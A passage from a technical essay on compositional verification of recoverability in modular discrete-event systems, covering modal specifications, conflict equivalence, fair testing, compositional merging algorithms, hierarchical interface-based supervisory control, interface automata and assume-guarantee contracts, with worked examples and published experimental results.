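The first two conditions define "refinement" in the survey *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008). The third adapts the survey's requirement for basic statements about states. The first condition alone is simulation, so the failed rule lacked the second.

Descriptions compose much as modules do. A shared event is a must move of the whole only if every module that shares it has a must move for it. It is a may move of the whole if every such module has at least a may move for it. An event that belongs to only one module keeps the status it has there. If each module fits its own description, the composed modules fit the composed description. Křetínský calls this result independent implementability.

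### The replacement test

The test for recoverability works on the composed description. One search goes forward from the initial states along may moves and collects every state the system might reach. Another goes backward from the recovery set along must moves and collects every state from which a way back certainly exists. The system passes if every state found by the forward search is also found by the backward search.

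The machine and its depot are no longer wrongly accepted. If the description of the depot lists *repair* as a may move, the state "waiting" has no path of must moves to "running", so the test fails. If it lists *repair* as a must move, the test passes, but M2 has no move for *repair* and so does not fit the description.

Suppose that, for the pump and its crew, *fail* and *leave* are may moves, *return* is a must move, and *repair* is a must move of both modules. The pair passes because *return* followed by *repair* leads back from (failed, away). If *return* is only a may move, the pair fails because the description also covers crews that never come back.

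The test saves work only if the descriptions are smaller than the modules. When every may move is also a must move and no detail is left out, the test is the same as checking the whole model directly. But if twenty modules have ten states each and their descriptions have two states each, the composed description has at most 2²⁰ states, about a million, while the composed modules could have 10²⁰. If a team changes one module, it only has to show that the new version still fits the old description, and the result for the whole model still holds.

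### Why a pass is reliable

Suppose the descriptions pass the test and the real modules have together reached some state c. Every move on the way to c has a matching may move in the composed description, so c is paired with a state d that the forward search found. Because the test passed, a path of must moves leads from d to a recovered state. Starting from c, the real modules can match this path one move at a time, and each step leads to another pair. The real state paired with the end of the path is therefore also recovered. Since c could be any reachable state, the real system is recoverable.

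The proof uses may moves for "every reachable state" and must moves for "some path". In *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan use the same division to prove and disprove properties in which "all" and "some" alternate to any depth, whereas conventional abstraction can prove only properties of all paths. Recoverability is disproved if the system can reach a state by must moves from which no sequence of may moves leads to recovery. In that case, no modules that fit the descriptions can form a recoverable whole.

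A failed test means that the descriptions permit an unrecoverable system, though the real system may still be recoverable. Suppose that may moves lead to a state d from which no must moves lead to recovery. For each description, one can construct a module that fits it, can make its share of the moves leading to d, and otherwise has only its must moves. Together these modules can reach d, and from there they have only must moves, so they can never recover.

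This argument matters because composing descriptions can lose information. Antonik and colleagues show two descriptions whose composition also fits a system that cannot be built by combining a module that fits the first with a module that fits the second. Such systems could in principle cause false alarms, but not here, because the construction always produces an actual module for each description.

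### Recoverable systems that fail the test

A recoverable system fails the test when its descriptions also fit modules that would not recover. Křetínský's example is a server that receives a request, either processes it directly or queries a database, and then sends a response. Suppose the server counts as recovered when it is ready for the next request, and the description lists both options as may moves because the designers have not chosen between them. A server that always processes requests directly is recoverable, but it fails the test because the description also fits a server with neither option, which would get stuck after its first request.

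Making both options must moves would be too strict, because it would exclude a server without a database. Křetínský discusses the disjunctive must, which avoids this by requiring a module to have at least one move from a given set. The backward search can then add a state once every move in such a set leads to a state it has already added, so the server now passes. When the moves in the set are shared with other modules, those modules have to be able to take part in all of them, because the description leaves open which one the server will have.

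Descriptions that merge states cause a problem that is harder to fix. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu explain how to derive may and must moves from a grouping of a module's states. One group has a may move to another if at least one of its states has a move there, and a must move if all of its states do. A queue, for example, might hold up to 100 jobs and count as recovered when it is empty, with a worker who can always serve the next job. The system is recoverable because serving at most 100 jobs empties the queue. A natural description has two states, "empty" and "not empty".

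Serving a job leads from "not empty" to "empty" only if exactly one job is waiting; otherwise it leads back to "not empty". Neither move is available in every state of the group, so neither is a must move, and the test fails. A disjunctive must would correctly record that one of the two moves is always available, but the backward search could not use it, because the search has not yet added "not empty", where one of the moves leads. The description also fits a queue that never gets shorter.

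Splitting the group does not help until every length has its own state. One service empties the queue only if its length is 1, leaves a single job only if its length is 2, and so on up to 100. The description then has 101 states, as many as the queue itself. To keep the description small, an engineer needs a separate argument that the number of waiting jobs goes down, such as a proof that a fixed recovery procedure of serving one job after another empties the queue.

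## Merging and shrinking modules without changing the answer

May and must moves could not summarise the queue of 100 jobs because they describe single steps, and no single step from "not empty" is sure to empty the queue. Supervisory control tools simplify each module according to what it can reach in any number of steps, which reduces the same queue to one state. The tools merge a few modules at a time and shrink each result before merging it with others. If the computation finishes, it gives the same answer as a direct check, so there are no false alarms.

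### Modules that no environment can tell apart

A tool that shrinks one module without looking at the others must replace it with a smaller module that gives the same answer in every possible system. Pilbrow and Malik define modules G and H as conflict equivalent if, for every environment T, G ‖ T is recoverable exactly when H ‖ T is.

Two modules can produce the same sequences of events and still not be equivalent. Suppose a depot answers *call* by sending a mechanic who can either *repair* the machine or *replace* it. A second depot has one mechanic who can only repair and one who can only replace, and it sends either one without notice. A machine that can be repaired but not replaced can always recover with the first depot, but with the second it gets stuck if the mechanic who comes can only replace.

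If modules G and H are equivalent, then G ‖ K and H ‖ K are also equivalent for any third module K. When G ‖ K runs in an environment T, G itself runs in the larger environment K ‖ T, and the same holds for H. Since equivalent modules give the same answer in every environment, G and H give the same answer in K ‖ T. A tool can therefore replace modules with equivalent ones, one after another, without changing the answer for the whole system.

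Tools also hide events that only one module uses. They relabel each such event as a silent move, which the module makes by itself and no other module can observe or prevent. Hiding these events does not affect whether the whole model is recoverable, and hiding the same events in two equivalent modules leaves them equivalent.

Conflict equivalence is the coarsest equivalence that preserves recoverability and is itself preserved under composition, so no method that ignores the environment can merge more. If another relation has both properties and relates G to H, it also relates G ‖ T to H ‖ T for every T. So for every T, either both compositions are recoverable or neither is, which means G and H are conflict equivalent.

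The one-way version is the conflict preorder. G is below H if G stays recoverable in every environment where H does. An engineer needs this property to use H as an interface for G. In the counterexample to the assume-guarantee rule, the depot that only takes calls is not below the depot that also repairs, because the machine can recover only with the depot that repairs.

### Fair testing

Process theorists arrived at almost the same relation while looking for a way to compare concurrent programs. In *Fair Testing*, Rensink and Vogler (2005) run a process together with a test that has its own success states. The process passes if every finite run of the two has already visited a success state or can still be extended to reach one. They call this "should-testing".

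Should-testing assumes fairness, so a communication channel may lose a message any finite number of times, but not forever. The older "must-testing" of De Nicola and Hennessy instead treats an endless silent loop as a catastrophe and ignores everything after it. Malik (2010) states in *The Language of Certain Conflicts of a Nondeterministic Process* that a finite system is recoverable exactly when it recovers in every run where each move that can happen infinitely often does. For the pump and its crew, this fairness assumption excludes the endless run without a repair.

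Hiding was the main obstacle to finding such a relation. A simpler relation compares only the events two processes may refuse after each history. Rensink and Vogler describe two processes that repeat an event *a*. The first offers *b* and *c* in turn, while the second picks one of them at the start and offers only that. The simpler relation treats the two as equal because after any number of *a*'s, each may refuse *b* or refuse *c*. Once *a* is hidden, the first process can always reach *b*, but the second cannot if it picked *c*. Should-testing distinguishes the two even before *a* is hidden because it depends on all their possible future behavior.

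*Fair testing revisited* (Malik, Streader and Reeves, 2004) introduced the conflict preorder and showed that it generalises the fair testing preorder. According to Malik, conflict equivalence differs from fair testing only in how it treats "certain conflicts", which are histories after which every environment gets stuck. Modules that differ only in what they do after such a history are still conflict equivalent, so conflict equivalence allows more merging than fair testing does.

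### The merging algorithm

Flordal and Malik (2009), in *Compositional Verification in Supervisory Control*, brought conflict equivalence into automatic checking. In its basic form, the algorithm has four steps:

1. In each module, hide the events that no other module uses, and shrink the result.
2. Choose a group of modules and replace them with their composition.
3. Hide the events that only the new module uses, and shrink it.
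4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until two modules are left, then compose these and check the result directly.

The algorithm stops merging when two modules remain because checking their composition directly is faster than shrinking it. It can also finish early. If some module has no recovered states, the whole system is unrecoverable, and if every state of every module counts as recovered, the whole system is recoverable. If the remaining modules fall into groups that share no events, the algorithm checks each group separately.

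Malik, Mohajerani and Fabian (2023) point out in *A survey on compositional algorithms for verification and synthesis in supervisory control* that when a team changes one module, results for the unmodified parts of the system stay valid. The team only has to redo the merges that include that module.

### Three ways to shrink a module

A known procedure converts any module into a standard form that is the same for all its equivalents, but it takes exponential time, and the result can be larger than the original. Tools therefore use a collection of quicker rules, each of which preserves conflict equivalence.

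The most productive rule merges states that have the same future apart from silent moves. Suppose that only the queue and its worker use the event *serve*. Once the tool has composed the two modules and hidden *serve*, a queue of any length can silently become empty. A queue of 7 and a queue of 70 can then both accept a new job, perhaps after some silent serving, and both can reach the recovered state. No environment can get stuck with one of these states but not another, so all 101 states merge into one. The merged queue can't be used to check that there are never more than 50 jobs waiting, because it no longer records the queue's length. In general, each kind of property needs its own equivalence.

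A second rule postpones choices by merging two states if the same moves from the same states lead to both and the same events can happen next in both. Suppose the two specialist mechanics have to *arrive* before they can start work. Then it makes no difference whether the depot chooses between them at *call* or at *arrive*, so the two states between these events can be merged. The states after *arrive* have to stay separate, since only *repair* can happen in one and only *replace* in the other. Merging them would turn the second depot into the first and hide the case in which the machine gets stuck.

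The third rule uses *certain conflicts*. In Malik's example, from a model of a car's central locking system, two modules are each recoverable but can get stuck together after the event *cmd*. The whole system may still be recoverable, because another module may prevent *cmd*. But if the other modules ever allow *cmd*, nothing they do afterwards can guarantee recovery, so the tool can discard the details of what follows.

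In the practical version of this rule, the tool looks for silent moves into states with no way back. Nothing can prevent a silent move, so the state it starts from is doomed too, even if it counts as recovered. The tool then deletes all moves out of doomed states and merges these states into one.

Some certain conflicts are harder to find. Suppose a module is in one of two states after *open*, and the environment cannot observe which. In the first state, only *close* leads to recovery, but in the second, *close* jams the module permanently. An environment that allows *close* risks the jam, and one that doesn't may leave the module stuck in the first state. Every environment that allows *open* therefore blocks, although no silent move leads to a dead end. Malik's algorithm finds all histories that make blocking unavoidable in this way by pairing each state with the set of states the module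 might be in instead, which can take exponential time.

### The two locks again

In the circular wait, process P takes lock 1 and then lock 2, and process Q takes them in the opposite order. Let each lock be a module with the states "free", "held by P" and "held by Q". The system then has four modules, and at first none of them has an event to itself. Merging P with both locks makes P's events local, so they become silent. The merged module has seven reachable states:

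| Holder of lock 1, holder of lock 2 | Silent moves | Moves shared with Q |
|---|---|---|
| nobody, nobody | to (P, nobody) | Q takes lock 1, to (Q, nobody); Q takes lock 2, to (nobody, Q) |
| P, nobody | to (P, P) | Q takes lock 2, to (P, Q) |
| P, P | to (nobody, nobody) | none |
| Q, nobody | none | Q takes lock 2, to (Q, Q) |
| nobody, Q | to (P, Q) | Q takes lock 1, to (Q, Q) |
| Q, Q | none | Q releases both, to (nobody, nobody) |
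| P, Q | none | none |

The first three states lie on a silent loop, so they merge into one, which I'll call "home" in what follows.

The state (P, Q) has no moves and is not recovered, so it is doomed. The state (nobody, Q) has a silent move to (P, Q), so it is doomed too, and the two merge. Four states remain: home, (Q, nobody), (Q, Q) and the doomed state. If Q takes lock 2 at home, the module goes to the doomed state.

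Besides this module, only Q remains, and it takes lock 2 first. The final check therefore has two reachable states, and the second has no path back home, so the system is unrecoverable. If a team rewrites Q to take lock 1 first, they can reuse the shrunk module without examining P or the locks again. The final check then goes from home to (Q, nobody), to (Q, Q) and back home, so the new system is recoverable.

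A failure found this way refers to merged states, so an engineer has to trace it back through the merges to see what P and Q did.

### Facts about the environment

Conflict equivalence covers every conceivable environment, but in a given system the tool knows the other modules. Pilbrow and Malik use four kinds of facts about them to shrink a module further:

| Kind of event | What is true of the rest of the system | What the tool may do in the module it is shrinking |
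|---|---|---|
| Always enabled | It can take part in the event in every state, if necessary after silent moves | Treat the event like a silent move in some rules |
| Selfloop-only | The event never changes its state | Add or remove moves with this event that lead back to the same state |
| Failing | The event always takes some module to a state with no way back | Redirect the event to a dead end |
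| Blocked | Some module shares the event but never has a move for it | Delete the event |

For the machine with a guard, *overfill* is a blocked event. Deleting this event makes the machine recoverable before the tool composes the machine with anything else.

These facts work like the assumptions in assume-guarantee reasoning, but the tool finds them itself by inspecting the other modules one at a time. An event is failing or blocked in the whole environment if it is failing or blocked in at least one of those modules. It is always enabled or selfloop-only if it is so in every other module that uses it. Unlike the assumptions in the usual rule, "always enabled" means that the environment is certain to be able to perform the event, as with a must move.

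An always enabled event may change the state of other modules, so it is not the same as a silent move. Pilbrow and Malik give an example in which hiding such an event makes an unrecoverable system look recoverable.

Using these facts can also mean repeating work when the model changes. A module shrunk under the assumption that *cmd* is always enabled is a valid replacement only in environments where that is true. If a team edits another module so that it sometimes blocks *cmd*, the tool has to shrink the first module again.

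### Experiments on industrial models

Pilbrow and Malik tested the algorithm on 26 models of manufacturing systems, communication protocols, car electronics and similar systems, with between 31 and 196 modules each. They used one 3.3 GHz core of a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. The tool abandoned any merge that exceeded 100,000 states and gave up if the final check exceeded 10⁸. The following results are for runs that used all four kinds of facts and the same basic strategy for choosing groups:

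| Model | Modules | States of the whole | Recoverable | Largest module during merging | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy railway, version 1 | 184 | 2.87 × 10¹⁷ | no | 19 states | 0.4 s |
| Toy railway, version 2 | 196 | 5.99 × 10¹² | yes | 1,705 states | 2.4 s |
| Tourist information system | 58 | 2.27 × 10¹¹ | yes | 6,351 states | 3.2 s |
| Car central locking | 65 | 4.59 × 10¹⁰ | yes | 2,500 states | 1.5 s |
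| Manufacturing system | 60 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰ | no | 96,049 states | 53.5 s |

The largest model of known size that passed was the second railway model, with 5.99 × 10¹² states. It is a better guide to what the method can verify than the first railway model, which is much larger but unrecoverable. Visiting every state of the first model once would take about nine years at a billion states a second, but the tool could stop as soon as it had proved the model unrecoverable.

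The facts about the environment mattered most for PROFIsafe, a communication protocol for industrial equipment. Its three versions have 82, 88 and 94 modules. Without these facts, the final check exceeded 10⁸ states for all three. With selfloop-only events, the tool verified them in 3.1, 5.5 and 16.3 seconds. Adding the other three kinds increased the times to 13.7, 52.3 and 61.5 seconds. Simplifying more early on can lead the tool to merge different groups later, and these are not always better.

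The order of merging had a large effect throughout. Pilbrow and Malik compared eight strategies. Only three solved every problem, and none of the eight was best on every model. On another railway model, with 3.94 × 10¹³ states, the fastest strategy took 6.3 seconds and the slowest took 504.5. That fastest strategy looked at groups of modules whose merging would make some event local, and merged the group with the smallest composition.

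Across all the models, merging states with the same future removed about 323,000 states, or 60 percent of the total, and took 113 seconds. The quick version of the certain-conflicts rule removed another 71,000 in 1.5 seconds.

### The worst case

These results depend on the modules shrinking well. If they do not, the final composition can be as large as that of the original modules, and trying to shrink them adds work. In their survey, Malik and colleagues recommend the method for systems with many loosely coupled modules, where merging a few soon makes some events local.

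The problem is PSPACE-complete in general, according to both Масopust and Rohloff and Lafortune's *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* (2005). Pilbrow and Malik call it NP-complete, citing a 2000 paper by Gohari and Wonham, but Rohloff and Lafortune describe that paper's results as NP-hardness, which is only a lower bound.

A PSPACE problem needs only a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes to solve. Here, a search can follow a path through the whole system while storing only the current state of each module. With twenty modules, it stores twenty entries, but the path may pass through a vast number of combinations of module states before it reaches a recovered state.

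### Many copies of one module

World models may contain many copies of the same module, such as identical sensors or agents. *Verifying Nonblockingness and Deadlock-Freeness in Isomorphic Module Systems* (Laštovičková and Masopust, 2026) covers copies that start in the same state, have private events, and share certain events that all of them must perform together.

If such a system can get stuck with k copies, it can also get stuck with k + 1. The extra copy can take the same steps as one of the others until they get stuck, and any way out for the larger group would also have been a way out for the original k. Rohloff and Lafortune had shown earlier that if any number of copies can get stuck, then some number no larger than the number of states in the template can too. For a template with 10 states, checking 10 copies is therefore enough to show whether any number of copies can get stuck.

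That check also avoids needing 10¹⁰ states, because it only has to record which of the template's states are occupied, not which copies occupy them. There are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets. Laštovičková and Masopust build these sets up gradually, so the search takes time proportional to at most m · 2ᵐ, where m is the smallest number of copies that gets stuck. They also proved that the problem remains PSPACE-complete as templates grow. The result does not cover jobs that compete for a pool, because a copy draws a unit without the other copies taking part.

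### Shared variables

In many models, modules read and write shared variables, such as a stock level or the number of free beds. A tool can translate these modules into ones that share events instead, but this adds many events, and the translation sometimes takes longer than the check itself. In *An Algorithm for Compositional Nonblocking Verification of Extended Finite-State Machines*, Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian therefore apply the merging method directly to the variables.

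Their algorithm treats each update, such as "set x to 2", as an event, so the usual shrinking rules apply without listing every value of x. When only one module uses a variable, the algorithm removes the variable and makes its values part of that module's states. If every variable is shared between modules, it merges two modules and tries again. In tests on two manufacturing systems of adjustable size, the algorithm was faster than earlier methods for some large models.

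In the pool of 10 units, both jobs use the number of free units, so the algorithm must merge the jobs before it can remove that variable. The merged module has the 57 states counted earlier, ten of which have no return. All its moves are now silent, and the jobs can reach one of those ten states from any of the other 47, so the certain-conflicts rule reduces the module to a single doomed state.

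## Interfaces that let each module be checked on its own

The merging algorithm needs a finished model, because it uses information about which events each module shares with the others. Teams that build the parts of a world model separately, or expect to replace a part later, can instead agree on interfaces before they build anything. An interface is a small model of how a module behaves towards the rest of the system. One team checks that its module fits the interface, and the other teams use the interface in place of the module in their own checks. A module that does nothing would pass a check that only rules out event sequences the interface doesn't allow, so the interface methods of supervisory control include further requirements.

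### Requests and answers

*Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control* (Leduc, Brandin and colleagues, 2005) considers systems in which a coordinator module sends a request to a low-level module, which carries it out and sends back an answer. A second paper with the same title, by Leduc, Lawford and Wonham (2005), allows any number of low-level modules, each with its own interface to the coordinator.

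The machine and the repair depot from the counterexample to the assume-guarantee rule fit this scheme. The machine is the coordinator, *call* is a request and *repair* is an answer. The depot's interface has two states, "ready" and "busy". *Call* moves it from ready to busy, and *repair* moves it back.

Leduc, Lawford and Dai (2006), in *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control of a Flexible Manufacturing System*, restate the conditions more clearly. In plain words, they are:

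- The coordinator shares only requests and answers with a low-level module, and low-level modules share no events with each other.
- In each interface, requests and answers alternate, beginning with a request. The interface counts as recovered exactly when no request is waiting for an answer.
- The coordinator accepts every answer that the interface allows at that moment.
- The low-level module accepts every request that the interface allows at that moment.
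- Immediately after a request, the low-level module can reach each answer that the interface allows, using only its private moves.
- Whenever no request is waiting, the low-level module can reach its own recovery set using only its private moves.

The last two checks require the coordinator to be recoverable when it runs with all the interfaces, and each low-level module to be recoverable when it runs with its own. None of the checks on the list involves two complete modules.

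The depot that takes calls but never repairs now fails, because it cannot reach the answer *repair* after a *call*. If the interface also allows the answer *replace*, a machine that can be repaired but not replaced fails too, because it cannot accept that answer.

### Why the local checks are enough

The main theorem is that the whole system is recoverable if all these conditions hold. To see why, take any state the system can reach. Some low-level modules may still be working on requests. Each can reach an answer, because it is recoverable together with its interface, and the interface does not count as recovered until the answer arrives. The coordinator accepts whichever answer comes, after which no request is waiting.

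The coordinator also has a path to recovery when it runs with the interfaces, and the real modules can follow this path. Whenever the path contains a request, the low-level module accepts it and can then reach the particular answer that comes next on the path. At the end of the path, the coordinator has recovered and no request is waiting, so each low-level module can use private moves to reach its own recovery set.

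The condition on answers applies only immediately after a request because a module may lose some options as it works. For example, a robot that has dropped a part can no longer report success, which the coordinator's path to recovery may have needed. The robot then reports failure, the coordinator accepts the report, and a new path to recovery starts from there.

### A factory with 181 automata

Leduc and colleagues tried the method on a model of the Atelier Inter-établissement de Productique, an automated manufacturing system. Pallets travel on a central conveyor loop and four external loops. Three robot stations assemble the products, and four transport units move pallets between the loops. Two of the stations can break down, and the third then takes over their work. The model contains 181 automata, divided into a coordinator and seven low-level modules, one for each station and transport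 unit.

Leduc and colleagues multiplied the sizes of the parts to estimate that the whole system could have up to 2.9 × 10²¹ states, though the reachable number is probably much smaller. A direct check quickly ran out of memory. The local checks all passed, which proves that the system is recoverable. They took 25 minutes and 760 MB of memory on a 750 MHz computer.

Checking modules separately reduces the work most when the interfaces are small. If the coordinator has at most N states, each of the n low-level modules at most L, and each interface at most K, a direct check may have to visit N × Lⁿ states. The largest local check, which covers the coordinator and all the interfaces, visits at most N × Kⁿ. Leduc and colleagues therefore recommend interfaces at least ten times smaller than their modules. With seven low-level modules, a tenfold difference reduces the bound by a factor of ten million.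 For the factory, they estimate a potential reduction of eleven orders of magnitude.

The actual number of states can be smaller than the bound. The seven interfaces could have multiplied the coordinator's number of states by 8,192, but they only doubled it, because most combinations never occur. One assembly station shrank from 1,795 states to 120 when it ran with its interface. In this method, the interfaces are part of the finished system and block requests that come at the wrong time.

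A team that changes a low-level module but not its interface only has to recheck that module. A change to the interface also affects the coordinator, but no other low-level module. Leduc and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could sell each machine with a verified model and an interface, so that customers would only need to design a coordinator. Ammann's plan for a shared infrastructure, in which new facts do not force a recheck of everything else, needs something similar for world models.

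### Interfaces that are at least as prone to blocking

Many modules have no clear master, and some requests never get an answer. Malik and Leduc's *Hierarchical Modelling of Manufacturing Systems Using Discrete Event Systems* drops the distinction between requests and answers. It lets an interface replace a module if the module is below the interface in the conflict preorder. The interface may then get stuck where the module would not, but it can always get stuck where the module can.

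The modules form a tree. Each consists of its own automata and possibly some submodules, which may have submodules of their own. There are two conditions:

- Modules share events only if those events belong to their interfaces. Unlike in the earlier method, two submodules may share an event directly if both interfaces contain it.
- For each module, compose its own automata with the interfaces of its submodules, and hide every event that is not in the module's own interface. The result must be below that interface in the conflict preorder.

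The interface at the top of the tree has one state, which counts as recovered, and no events. Being below this interface in the preorder means being recoverable.

The proof that these checks suffice is by induction from the bottom of the tree up. F(H) denotes module H together with everything beneath it, I(H) denotes H's interface, and G ≲ K means that G is below K. The statement to prove is that F(H) ≲ I(H) for every module H, once the private events are hidden. A module at the bottom has no submodules, so for it this statement is exactly the condition its team checked.

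Now let H have its own automata G and submodules L₁ to Lₖ, and suppose that the claim holds for each submodule. Then

F(H) = G ‖ F(L₁) ‖ … ‖ F(Lₖ) ≲ G ‖ I(L₁) ‖ … ‖ I(Lₖ) ≲ I(H).

The first comparison replaces one submodule at a time with its interface, which is valid because the preorder covers every environment, including the rest of the system. Hiding events does not invalidate the replacement, since no other module uses them. The second comparison is the check that H's team performed. At the top of the tree, the claim means that the whole system is recoverable.

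The argument doesn't depend on how a submodule works inside, so a team can replace it at any time with another module that is below the same interface, and nobody else has to repeat a check.

### Interfaces with silent moves

Every module has at least one valid interface, which is the module itself with its private events hidden. That interface may be too large to be useful, but the shrinking rules can reduce it automatically. For example, the four-state module left over from process P and the two locks could serve as an interface for Q's team.

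This interface is unrecoverable by itself, which the method allows anywhere except at the top of the tree. Malik and Leduc give a similar interface for the whole factory in *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control Using the Conflict Preorder*. That interface can block if more than six pallets enter, so whoever uses the factory as a module must prevent that.

Interfaces in this method often need silent moves. After an assembly station receives a pallet, it may report success, repair or failure, and the coordinator cannot influence which. The interface therefore has silent moves into three states, each offering one answer, and an environment has to handle all three. If the interface instead offered all three answers in one state, an environment that accepts only success would be recoverable with the interface but could get stuck with the real station. The earlier method needs no silent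 moves here, because it already requires the coordinator to accept every answer.

Malik and Leduc remodelled the factory with 209 automata in 13 modules on three levels. Its reachable state space exceeds 10⁸ states, and their tool could not check it directly. The local comparisons took seconds on an ordinary desktop computer:

| Module | States in its local check | Time to compare with its interface |
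|---|---|---|
| Top-level coordinator | 18,101,632 | 5.89 s |
| External loops 1 and 2 | 1,636 | 1.46 s |
| External loop 3 | 442 | 0.24 s |
| External loop 4 | 1,854 | 0.19 s |
| Largest transport unit | 204 | 0.22 s |

The middle level matters because the coordinator's check grows with the number of interfaces attached to it. An earlier model of the same behaviour had only two levels, and its coordinator reached 2.6 × 10¹⁰ states. Grouping the stations and transport units by loop, with one interface per loop, cut the number of states more than a thousandfold.

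### The heaters again

In the example of two heaters with a shared button, the comparison rejects an interface that leaves out too much. A designer might propose an interface with a single recovered state in which *press* is always possible, because *press* is always possible for a heater and a heater can always return to "off", its recovered state.

The heater is not below this interface, because the comparison fails if even one environment can always recover with the interface but not with the heater. A second heater that starts in the opposite state is such an environment. With the interface, the second heater can always recover, because one press turns it off if it is on. With the real heater, each press swaps which of the two is on, so they are never off together.

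Other one-state interfaces also fail. If *press* is never possible, an environment that *press* would jam appears safe with the interface, but the real heater would let it jam. If the single state does not count as recovered, the heater passes the comparison only because nothing can recover together with such an interface, so every check that uses it fails. The heater can serve as its own interface, but this saves no work.

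If we now add a private off switch to the heater, hiding the switch turns it into a silent move from "on" to "off", and the heater is then below the original one-state interface. The heater can follow any path to recovery that an environment has with the interface, and then switch itself off. The other heater's team only has to check their heater with the one-state interface. That check passes, so the pair is recoverable however the two heaters start.

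### Interface automata

In software engineering, the best-known formal interfaces are the interface automata that de Alfaro and Henzinger introduced in 2001. An interface automaton distinguishes the messages a component receives from those it sends. An error occurs when one component sends a message that its partner cannot receive at that moment. Two components are compatible if some environment can keep them out of every error state.

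To test this, a tool composes the two automata and marks the error states. It then removes every state from which the components could reach an error by themselves, whatever the environment does. If the initial state remains, the components are compatible.

Suppose a depot orders parts from a supplier. If the parts arrive, the depot sends *repair* to the machine. Otherwise it sends *decline*, which the machine cannot receive. The depot and the machine are still compatible, because a supplier that always delivers would prevent the error. Their combined interface then includes the assumption that the supplier delivers, and a later check has to confirm it. This approach works well for finding mismatches early, before the whole system has been built.

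Compatibility does not guarantee recovery. A depot that accepts every call and never sends anything cannot cause an error, so it is compatible with the machine, even though the machine then waits forever. The rule for replacing components lets a new component accept more messages than the old one and send fewer, so a silent depot may replace one that repairs. Leduc and colleagues note that the compatibility conditions for interface automata resemble those in their own method, but their method also requires that the low-level module be able to reach its answers. The proof of recovery depends on this requirement.

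Compatibility is also defined between two components. *A generalised theory of Interface Automata, component compatibility and error* argues that this pairwise definition does not scale to assemblies of many components, and keeps errors as explicit states of the model instead of removing them.

### Services that can always finish

In research on communicating services and workflows, the property equivalent to recoverability is called weak termination. *Constructing Weakly Terminating Interface Protocols* (Bera and Willemse, 2026) defines it as the ability to reach the final state from every reachable state. For communicating components, this also means that no messages are left unread.

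The components in this research communicate asynchronously, so a sender does not wait until the receiver is ready. They can therefore get stuck in a way that synchronous composition rules out. A client's protocol is often the server's with sending and receiving exchanged. Suppose a server in the state "ready" can either receive *start* or send *error*, and its client can either send *start* or receive *error*. If both send at once, the server moves to its error state, where it cannot receive *start*, and the client moves to its working state, where it cannot receive *error*. If neither has another move, the two messages are never received, although each protocol can finish on its own.

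Earlier work excluded such cases by restricting protocol structure. Wherever the protocol branched, only one side could make the choice. Every path from a branching point to a point where branches met had to involve both the server and a client. Each client also had to mirror the entire server protocol, including functions it never used, and neither side could send the same message from two different states.

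Bera and Willemse loosened these restrictions. A client may now leave out messages it could send, such as a request it never makes, but it must still accept everything the server might send. They proved that a server whose protocol meets their structural conditions weakly terminates with any such client, and extended the result to several clients. ComMA, an open-source tool for specifying software interfaces, now looks for violations of these conditions and reports termination problems during design.

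The guarantee can also extend to whole networks. *A Component Framework where Port Compatibility Implies Weak Termination*, by Bera, van Hee and colleagues, requires only that the connections between components be compatible and form no cycles. *Construction of asynchronous communicating systems* gives a compositional method for building such systems so that the property always holds. These results guarantee recovery as fully as a direct check would, without searching the composed states. However, they apply only to systems built according to their rules. Those rules concern the exchange of messages, so they do not directly cover two jobs that compete for units from a pool.

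### What the interfaces cost

All these methods require modules to interact only through their interfaces, so real systems may have to be remodelled to fit. In the original factory model, one automaton recorded that a pallet must arrive at a gate before it can leave. The coordinator needs information about the arrival, but the departure is internal to the assembly station, so Leduc and colleagues had to split the automaton and connect the halves through a request. In a world model, the greater danger is an interaction missing from every interface, like the heat that linked the load balancer to the thermal manager.

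Someone must also choose the hierarchy. *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* (2025) proposes to automate this step by clustering. Designing the interfaces takes work too. Malik and Leduc found that theirs sometimes had to expose more about a module than they wanted. For example, the interface for one conveyor loop had to track how many pallets the loop could still take.

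Checking an interface against its module can also take a lot of computation. Tools can verify the request-and-answer conditions in polynomial time, but the known algorithms for the conflict preorder take exponential time. Ware and Malik (2011), in *A State-Based Characterisation of the Conflict Preorder*, gave an algorithm that compares the sets of states two modules can reach. According to Malik and Leduc, it can handle several thousand states. For the factory, they first shrank each module with the polynomial rules and compared only the result, so the exponential running time caused no trouble there.

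Finally, the methods can reject systems that are recoverable. Suppose a machine has to call the depot and then open a hatch before the depot can repair it. The machine can always open the hatch, so the whole system is recoverable. But the interface allows *repair* as soon as the machine has called, before the machine can accept it, so the request-and-answer method rejects the design. The conflict preorder accepts it, because it only requires that the machine can eventually accept the repair. The preorder rejects the assembly station's interface without silent moves, which the request-and-answer method accepts, so neither set of conditions implies the other.

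Rejections under the preorder usually come from an interface that is more prone to blocking than its module. If an assembly station never fails, but its interface includes a silent move to a state where only failure is possible, a coordinator that cannot handle failure will be rejected. The station's team can then offer a more precise interface, but this rules out using a cheaper station that does fail. Leduc and colleagues accept such rejections so that the teams can work independently, and acknowledge that the rejections can force an overly conservative design.

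## Writing recovery contracts for shared resources and mutual dependence

Interfaces regulate which events modules exchange and in what order. Two jobs that draw on one pool also need a rule about how much each may hold, and two services that depend on each other to restart need a rule about which restarts first. Engineers can write both rules as assume-guarantee contracts, which pair what a module guarantees with the conditions it relies on. Standard contracts cannot express that a path to recovery exists, so a recovery contract has to guarantee something more specific.

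### Assumptions and guarantees

*Un modele générique de contrat* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) gave an early mathematical model of such contracts, and *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) states the definitions compactly. The definitions start from the set of all conceivable behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete run of the system. A module is the set of behaviours it allows, and combining modules keeps only the behaviours that all of them allow. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, the assumption and the guarantee. An environment is acceptable if all its behaviours lie in A. A module M meets the contract if M and any acceptable environment together produce only behaviours in G, that is, if M ∩ A ⊆ G.

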